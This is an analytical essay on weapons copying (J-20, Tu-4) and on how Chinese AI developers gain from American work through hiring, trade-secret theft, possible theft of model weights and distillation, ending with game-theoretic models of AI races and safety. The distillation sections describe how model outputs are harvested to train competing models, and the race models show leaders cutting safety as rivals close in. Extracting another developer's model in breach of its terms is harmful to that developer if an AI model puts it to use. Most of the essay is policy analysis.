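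The J-20's shape also suggests that China had not fully mastered stealth. It has canards, small wings in front of the main ones, which make it more visible to radar from the front. Chinese designers may have accepted this because they lacked the flight software to control a stealthier shape.

Gilli and Gilli have much weaker evidence on the rest of the software. They cite Chinese media reports of problems with the J-20's flight control and infer that China must also be behind in the harder software that combines data from radar and other sensors. This is a reasonable guess, but they had warned in 2018 that nobody can judge sensors and software from a photograph.

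They also argue that copying saved China little money. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent. But those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest if the J-20 is the worse aircraft.

The US Air Force studied restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011, and found that the restart alone would cost about $10 billion. Gilli and Gilli treat this as the hardest test of their theory, since the United States already had all the knowledge a spy could steal. But the sum must also cover new tooling and suppliers, so it doesn't measure how much know-how had been lost.

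The comparison also gave Germany more time than China. Gilli and Gilli follow the German navy for seven years after its first ships of the new type entered service in 1909, but they follow the J-20 for only about a year. In 1910, Germany had an engine problem too. Its first ships had smaller guns than Dreadnought and old-fashioned piston engines, and German battleships didn't get turbines until 1912.

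### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, and developing and building it cost the United States more than the Manhattan Project. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850.

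Tupolev's staff took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. They measured and drew tens of thousands of parts, and hundreds of factories and institutes had to learn to make them. Even sheet metal was a problem, because the American sheets were sized in inches and Soviet mills rolled metric ones. A slightly thicker sheet added weight and a slightly thinner one lost strength, so the engineers had to work out where to use each. The finished aircraft was only about 1 per cent heavier than the original.

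The Tu-4 was not an exact copy, however, because it had Soviet guns and engines. The engines came from Arkady Shvetsov's design bureau, which had begun in the 1930s by building engines under licence from Wright, the American company whose engines powered the B-29. The Soviet Union could therefore replace the part that would have been hardest to copy, which China could not do for the J-20.

The table compares the three copies. The development times are approximate, because it is debatable when each project began.

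| Original and copy | Years to develop original | Years to develop copy | Years between entering service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought, first German equivalent | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B-29, Tu-4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| F-22, J-20 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

The time between original and copy grew longer, as Gilli and Gilli would predict. But the leaders also took far longer to develop their own weapons, and the follower did not clearly need less time than the leader in any of these cases. Copying an advanced weapon seems to have been slow even when it was supposedly easy. The quality of the copies is better evidence for Gilli and Gilli, since the Tu-4 nearly equalled the B-29 while the J-20 of 2017 fell well short of the F-22.

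The Soviets also had three complete B-29s, whereas China never had an F-22, only files and the remains of an older aircraft. A closer parallel to the Tu-4 is China's J-15 naval fighter, which Chinese engineers copied from a Russian Su-33 bought from Ukraine. Although they had a complete aircraft of decades-old design, the J-15 suffered fatal accidents that Gilli and Gilli blame largely on its flight software. Its engines were so weak that it could take off from a carrier's ramp only with half its fuel or half its missiles. The J-15 supports their argument better than the J-20 does, because it shows that even having a complete aircraft was no longer enough to make a good copy.

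### Whether a follower needs an exact copy

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, which appeared in International Security, the journal that had published the original argument. Much depends on whether a follower needs an exact copy or can compete with different or cheaper weapons. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues that China's J-20 could have gained from stolen American designs without being a direct copy of the F-22. In the same magazine's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*, James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, says espionage made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be".

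That claim is compatible with everything Gilli and Gilli found. They measure how far the J-20 falls short of the F-22, not how much worse the J-20 would have been without theft. Stolen designs may well have saved China years, since it took about as long as the United States to develop a stealth fighter even though it had previously built only old Soviet designs.

The political scientist Robert Farley raised a related objection, that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli reply that being second may be worth little, because even a tiny flaw may reveal a stealth aircraft to enemy radar. They add that China was trying to beat the Americans at stealth, rather than choosing a "second best" fighter built around other strengths, as Russia perhaps had. Their reply is convincing for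 a fight between two stealth fighters, but much less so for a war against a neighbour that has none.

A country can also attack an expensive weapon with a cheap one. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars or less, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that such weapons are often much cheaper than their targets, but replied that the United States can do the same. He also asked why China was building carriers and stealth fighters if it thought missiles were enough. But China might want carriers for other reasons, such as prestige or operating far from home, so building them doesn't show that it doubts its missiles.

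In a policy brief later that year, *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) extended their argument to new technologies. They wrote that complexity makes an established military power harder to disrupt as well as harder to copy, especially with ships and aircraft meant to face a capable enemy.

### How the argument has held up since 2019

China has solved more of its engine problem than Gilli and Gilli expected. At the Zhuhai air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines. By the 2022 show, according to The Washington Times (2022), Chinese state media were celebrating J-20s with engines made in China. China stopped depending on Russian engines within a few years by improving an existing engine, but the more powerful WS-15 intended for the J-20 took far longer. It apparently flew on the aircraft in 2023, though outsiders don't know how reliable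 it is.

China can also build stealth fighters in quantity. Outside estimates put the J-20 fleet above 200 by 2025, more than the roughly 185 F-22s in American service, though the United States also had hundreds of F-35s. China displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and in September 2025 it released footage of the naval version, the J-35, taking off from its newest carrier with an electromagnetic catapult. Gilli and Gilli had reported that China was looking for a replacement for the J-15, and the J-35 appears to be it.

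They also wrote in April 2019 that no other country had a fighter like the F-22. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether that is still true, because it depends on radar visibility, sensors and software, and neither government publishes reliable figures on these. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the United States can no longer take its military lead over China for granted, or soon won't be able to. That judgement covers far more than fighters, so it could be right even if the J-20 is still inferior to the F-22.

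An air battle between India and Pakistan in May 2025 supports the view that a follower can do well without matching the best aircraft. American officials said Pakistan had used Chinese-made J-10s, which are not stealth fighters, to shoot down at least two Indian aircraft, one of them a modern French Rafale. Long-range missiles and good information about the enemy's position probably mattered more than the J-10 itself. But one battle between other countries' pilots is weak evidence about how China would do against the United States.

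Of Gilli and Gilli's predictions, the one about drones has proved the least accurate. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the earlier excitement about cheap drones looked "surreal" and that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away. Since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers. He was right that simple countermeasures stop many of them, but because the drones are cheap, an army can lose most of them and still do great damage with the rest. The complexity of the best weapons protects the leading country less if cheap weapons can do part of the same job.

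Their main claim, that a country can't quickly build an equal fighter through theft, has held up well. China needed about two decades and a huge investment to get the J-20 into service, and several more years to improve its engines. But they underestimated how soon persistence would produce results. They told Gady that political will could not replace experience, which is true in the short run, but a government with enough will can keep funding the work until its engineers have that experience.

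### What a thief can take and what stays with the maker

How hard a weapon is to copy depends on how much of its capability lies in the object itself and how much in the organisation that made it. Soviet engineers could see and measure most of what made the B-29 a good bomber, and their own industry could supply much of the rest. A modern jet engine's performance, by contrast, depends on how the maker cast the turbine blades, and a tiny impurity from casting can ruin an engine even if its shape is perfect.

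Theory may be the easiest part of a weapon to acquire. In 1962, a Soviet physicist explained in an open scientific journal how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineers used that work to design the F-117. The Soviet Union never fielded a stealth fighter, although it had the theory first.

Using a stolen weapon is much easier than making more of them. Soviet pilots could fly a captured B-29 long before Soviet factories could build one, but until then the Soviet Union had only the aircraft it had captured. Stolen model weights don't have this limit because they can be copied.

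## Copying and state direction in Chinese AI today

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Chinese developers have gained from American AI in other ways, some legal and some disputed, and the quality of the evidence for these varies widely.

| Channel | Publicly established | Alleged by US officials | Feared |
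|---|---|---|---|
| Published work, open models | Common and mostly legal | | |
| Hired staff | A Chinese start-up courted a Google engineer | | Recruits bring secrets as well as skill |
| Trade secrets | The same engineer stole Google files | He did it to benefit the Chinese government | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Model weights | No confirmed state theft | | A state secretly runs a stolen model |
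| Distillation | Chinese papers describe it | Six companies did it on an industrial scale | It undoes the chip controls |
| Restricted chips | Chinese developers use computing abroad | Large-scale smuggling | A stock of chips that nobody has counted |

### Open work, hired staff and the Ding case

Researchers in China and the United States read the same papers, and many companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A table of models from the research group Epoch AI includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A Chinese developer can therefore learn from its rivals at home as well as from American companies, and it probably gains a lot this way, though nobody can say how much.

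Engineers hired from a competitor can bring practical skill that documents don't convey, as former ASML engineers have done on China's lithography project. Changing jobs is usually legal, but taking the old employer's files along is theft. The best-documented case of this in AI is Linwei Ding's.

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai city government and wrote that he planned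 to help China get internationally competitive computing power.

The files described the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train large models. Ding therefore stole knowledge of how to build computing capacity, much as A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs. Anyone with the files would still have needed a factory able to make the chips.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of such intent or knowledge and threw out all seven espionage counts on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let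 the trade-secret verdict stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus.

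The case shows that an insider at a leading AI company could take thousands of pages and go unnoticed for some time. It is poor evidence of state espionage. Klaus Fuchs had a courier and received questions from Moscow, while Ding seems to have had no handler and sought official support after taking the files. The Shanghai programme may have encouraged him by rewarding people who brought useful technology to China, but a reward that anyone can apply for is a much looser form of direction than an order to steal.

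### Why a theft of weights might stay hidden

The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief can copy a file without removing the original, so the company may never notice. A government that does notice may prefer to keep quiet, as the United States did about its decoded Soviet telegrams for almost half a century.

A company that sold a stolen frontier model as its own would run a considerable risk of being caught, because the original developer could compare the two models' answers. There is also no sign of such theft in the public record of Chinese models, which have mostly stayed several months behind the frontier. But a military or intelligence agency could use a stolen model in secret, and public tests can't rule that out.

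### How distillation transfers skill

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher, and the model that learns from its answers the student.

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. In the simplest form of distillation, the developer adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable, which means reducing this sum:

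loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + ln p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student assigns to each token. If the student gives a token a probability of 10 per cent, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90 per cent, the token adds only 0.1.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities at each step, which teaches it more per example. Customers of a commercial model mostly see only the finished text. But a worked answer to a hard problem can still save the student much trial and error, and the developer can discard any answers that turn out to be wrong.

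AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. This is very little data by the field's standards, but it could be useful because Qwen2.5-72B was already a strong model. Absorptive capacity therefore seems to matter here as well.

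The student learns only what the teacher's answers show, so its developer doesn't get the teacher's training methods or the experiments that led to them. The developer also still needs advanced chips to train the student and run it for users. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. East German industry may have had a similar problem, since it patented less where its spies delivered more.

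Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, may show another limit. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

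The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a developer who trained on their answers would have collected few good examples of hacking. The institutes switched those safeguards off for testing. But Moonshot may have spent little effort on the model's hacking ability, and Kimi K3 still beat the best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on both tests.

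### What the US agencies allege

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms. It calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and says the practice has made their development much faster and cheaper.

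The agencies infer that distillation is the core from how large and sophisticated the campaigns were. Like the page count of the stolen atomic papers, that is evidence of effort more than of benefit. Developers usually train a large model on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a small fraction of the data. But a small set of good examples late in training can improve a model a lot, so the fraction doesn't show how much distillation helped either.

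Some details look careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek had first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, or got the dates of the campaign wrong. They also name gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI had released it for anyone to download and use.

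The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 arrived in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect the model's answers and train on them. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one. If the agencies are right about Fable 5, Moonshot must still have got most of Kimi K3's ability from other sources, possibly including earlier distillation.

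These problems don't disprove that the campaigns happened. American companies can see who is querying their models, and the agencies may have had access to the companies' records. But the advisory gives outsiders little to check, so the scale of the campaigns remains an official allegation.

The agencies also don't claim that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns. They write that it was "likely" aware of them.

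They advise American companies to detect distillation, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The CIA similarly supplied Soviet buyers with doctored chips in the 1980s. If the altered answers work, Chinese developers will have to spend more time checking what they collect, as Soviet physicists did.

### The argument over how much it matters

For its November 2026 report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's account, the documents show distillation moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material.

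The papers are good evidence because the people who did the work wrote them. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described producing foreign-language training data with two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans that helped train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. Both papers cover smaller models trained for particular tasks, so they don't prove that Chinese companies built their best models this way.

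One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

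All of them have an interest in their answer. The American government wants to justify restrictions, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work, as did the Soviet physicists who quarrelled with the old spies. The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though some of the conduct could break a contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones. But the officials' reply doesn't address the American claim about how much distillation helped, since a standard practice can account for most of a follower's progress.

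The two people close to the developers probably have the stronger argument for now. Distillation works best on a student model that is already capable, so engineering and data must have contributed a good deal. To measure how much distillation contributed, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison for one of its leading models.

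Distillation also fits awkwardly as espionage. The developer collects answers that the American company offers to customers, often paying for them, and learns nothing about how the company's model works internally. Distillation is closer to reverse engineering, except that a buyer who takes a machine apart usually hasn't agreed to terms that forbid it.

### What the Chinese state directs

In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package called AI+Manufacturing, which includes guidance that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. The aim is to make AI cheaper and easier to use in China's huge manufacturing sector. The government documents that Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to distil American models. A factory could follow the guidance by using a large Chinese model to train a small one that runs on its own machines.

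The state has a bigger role in building data centres. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), the central government has explicitly backed a strategy of regional expansion. *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate have drawn data centres to a city in Inner Mongolia. A campus with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts opened there in August, and DeepSeek is reportedly planning its own. The newspaper's experts credit China's "institutional advantages". But the campus belongs to the Envision Group, a green technology company, and at least some of the developers seem to be coming for the price of power.

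The state leaves most decisions about the models to companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The Chinese developers compete for users and investors, and many of them give their weights away. Z.ai, for example, was founded by researchers from Tsinghua University and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. CAISI (2026), the American institute that co-tested Kimi K3, reports that Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Private investors are taking much of the risk that a ministry would have taken in the Soviet Union.

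This is very different from the Soviet decision to copy IBM, which committed a whole industry to one approach. If a Chinese developer chooses the wrong method, others will have tried different ones. Many developers will also repeat each other's work, which a planner would regard as waste.

No Chinese body is known to direct the development of AI models as Beria's Special Committee directed the Soviet atomic bomb project. Chipmaking, especially lithography, is closer to that pattern. The state has mostly supported model developers rather than directed them, so their success isn't good evidence of what a crash programme can do. State support may still have been important. Cheap power and government demand help every developer at once, so comparing Chinese companies wouldn't reveal the effect of that support.

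### Restricted chips and the compute gap

American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. In the commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) lists three foreign sources that have kept Chinese developers close to the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the output of American models. Renting is easier to document than smuggling. Moonshot clearly uses foreign data centres, because it told people who spoke to Reuters what it would lose without them. There is no reliable public count of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

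Cottier and Bye (2026) made the best public estimate for a single Chinese site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which Epoch AI published in November. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite pictures, and used the size and type of the units to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then worked out which Huawei chips would fill each building, based on estimates of what the company was selling a few months before the building opened.

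Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older kind, with the combined performance of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 per cent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. This range does not include the uncertainty in the figure for Colossus 2.

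Horinger is probably among the largest AI sites in China, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it held only about 11 per cent of all 910C chips by August. The gap is smaller when whole countries are compared. Tao cites estimates from 2025 that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of roughly five to one.

China is closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centres of every kind at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. That is over two-fifths of the American total, so China mainly lacks good chips to put inside them. This fits the pattern of earlier state programmes. A government can quickly order land, power stations and construction, but it cannot order a high yield from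 a chip factory.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The think tank wants strict controls, but if its estimate is even roughly right, an American decision to allow such sales could help China more than any known theft.

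### How far behind Chinese models are

In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. This is the latest official estimate of the lag in months. CAISI tested software engineering, hacking, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, partly with problems it had kept private so that developers could not train on them. Later estimates mostly give percentages or cover only open-weight models.

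| Source | Period | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| Mozilla, open models | September 2026 | 4 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports the Stanford figure, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the Bloomberg one. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the Mozilla figure, which matches a separate finding by Epoch AI that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The most recent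 figure is from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-run newspaper.

A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, 6 per cent below the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored two weeks earlier. But it also scored below OpenAI's o3, which came out seven and a half months earlier, in April, and scored 146.8. Bloomberg's 6 per cent figure uses a different scale, so it could correspond to a longer or shorter delay.

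The lag also depends on when someone measures it. In July 2025 an Alibaba model scored 145.3, slightly below o3, which was then about three months old. A measurement at the end of July would have put China three or four months behind. By December the best American models had improved, but the new DeepSeek model scored no higher than Alibaba's had in the summer. The margins of error for o3 and the Alibaba model overlap, so their order is uncertain.

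Models rarely have equal scores, so analysts must also choose which American model to compare with a Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that picking the nearest American model above or below the Chinese one biases the result, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores. Release timing also affects the comparison. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before customers could use it. If American companies hold their best models back for longer, public comparisons will make China look closer than it is.

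Axios reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, the design of what users see on a website, and suggested that the American lead might be gone. The joint test of its hacking ability, published a week later, showed it well behind. Both results can be right, since they concern different skills.

The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed in percentages, as both sides of the dispute over distillation assume, but not clearly in months. CAISI put the lag at eight months in 2026, and Epoch AI found an average of seven months for the years since 2023. Their methods differ, so the two numbers don't prove that the lag has stayed the same. But they do suggest that how Chinese developers kept pace with less computing power may be the harder thing to explain.

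### Why neither figure measures copying

One appealing but questionable way to estimate how much copying has helped China is to compare its actual lag with the lag expected from its computing power, and to credit copying with the difference. Suppose the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year (an invented rate). A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would then be about 14 months behind. If its models trail by only eight months, copying would seem to have saved six months.

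But if computing power grew tenfold a year, the same shortage would put China about eight months behind, leaving no difference to attribute to copying. The estimate for copying also includes anything else that could make up the difference, such as better algorithms, better data selection, or chips rented abroad. National totals don't show how much computing power any one developer has for training, since companies use a large share of their chips to serve customers.

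The Horinger figure is even less suitable, because it compares the hardware of two data centres at one moment and doesn't describe any model. Distillation also makes the two factors hard to separate. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Without the shortage, the same developers might distil less and experiment more.

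A sudden end to copying would be more informative, and something close to one happened in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, and several Chinese releases were delayed, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But Washington also restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad that month. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two as a joint clampdown, and nobody can tell from the delays which did more harm.

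Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No Chinese company has given a comparable figure for losing access to American models' answers, and few would want to, since a large figure would support the American accusation.

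## Mathematical models of spying in an AI race

Even a good estimate of the time a theft saved doesn't show whether the theft made the world more dangerous. Several researchers have approached that question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In their models, rivals can go faster by taking less care, and an accident hurts everyone. None of the models includes a spy, but spying would change some of their quantities, so its effects can be worked out.

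### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the basic model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how careful to be. The symbols are:

- n, the number of teams.
- c, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ, the highest possible capability. When µ is large, capability tends to decide the race and cutting corners gains a team little.
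- s, the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- c − s, the team's score. The highest score wins.
- e, enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.
- Δ, the lead, meaning the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care whose AI works, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

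Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, which gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, the highest level at which it still wins the race. Choosing less would add risk without any benefit. If the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

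For example, suppose the capabilities are 1 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.7, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3 and get a payoff of almost 0.3, about twice the 0.14 it would get by losing. When the leader's safety is 0.5, winning and losing are both worth 0.1 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake.

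### How theft narrows the lead

Now suppose that spies raise the follower's capability from 0.6 to 0.8. The lead halves to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
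| 0.2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages show the direction of the effect, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure a real laboratory's capability and safety on the same scale. Spies could cause the effect without stealing a finished model, because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, less ambitious thefts can also erase much of a leader's advantage.

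The theft in this example also harms the thief. The follower's payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.05 because it still loses and the leader's AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The follower would gain only if the theft put it more than 0.08 ahead of the leader. Real governments steal even when they don't expect to overtake anyone, partly because coming second can still be valuable, as it was with the atomic bomb. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI matters, so their model suits a race for one decisive breakthrough much better than ordinary competition between AI companies.

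### What rivals know about each other

Spies also report how far a rival has got. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all teams' capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities.

| µ | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
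|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both teams are strong. As µ grows, the probability that both teams are weak falls faster than the probability that they are close in capability.

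Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", and say in their summary that danger increases the more teams know. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to race or pause, repeats the warning. But the summary is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the 2013 paper that knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when µ and enmity are low. In the table it is safer when µ is 1, even though enmity is fairly high.

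Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The higher score no longer always wins. Instead, with scores k₁ and k₂,

chance that team 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) ÷ [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better score always wins, as in the original model.

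In the model, knowing both teams' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if the race is decisive enough. In the main illustration, this happens when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains a team too little to be worth the risk, and the benefit of learning that one is far ahead or far behind matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in a project, when nobody knows what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, spies who report on a rival's progress are more likely to do harm near the end of the race.

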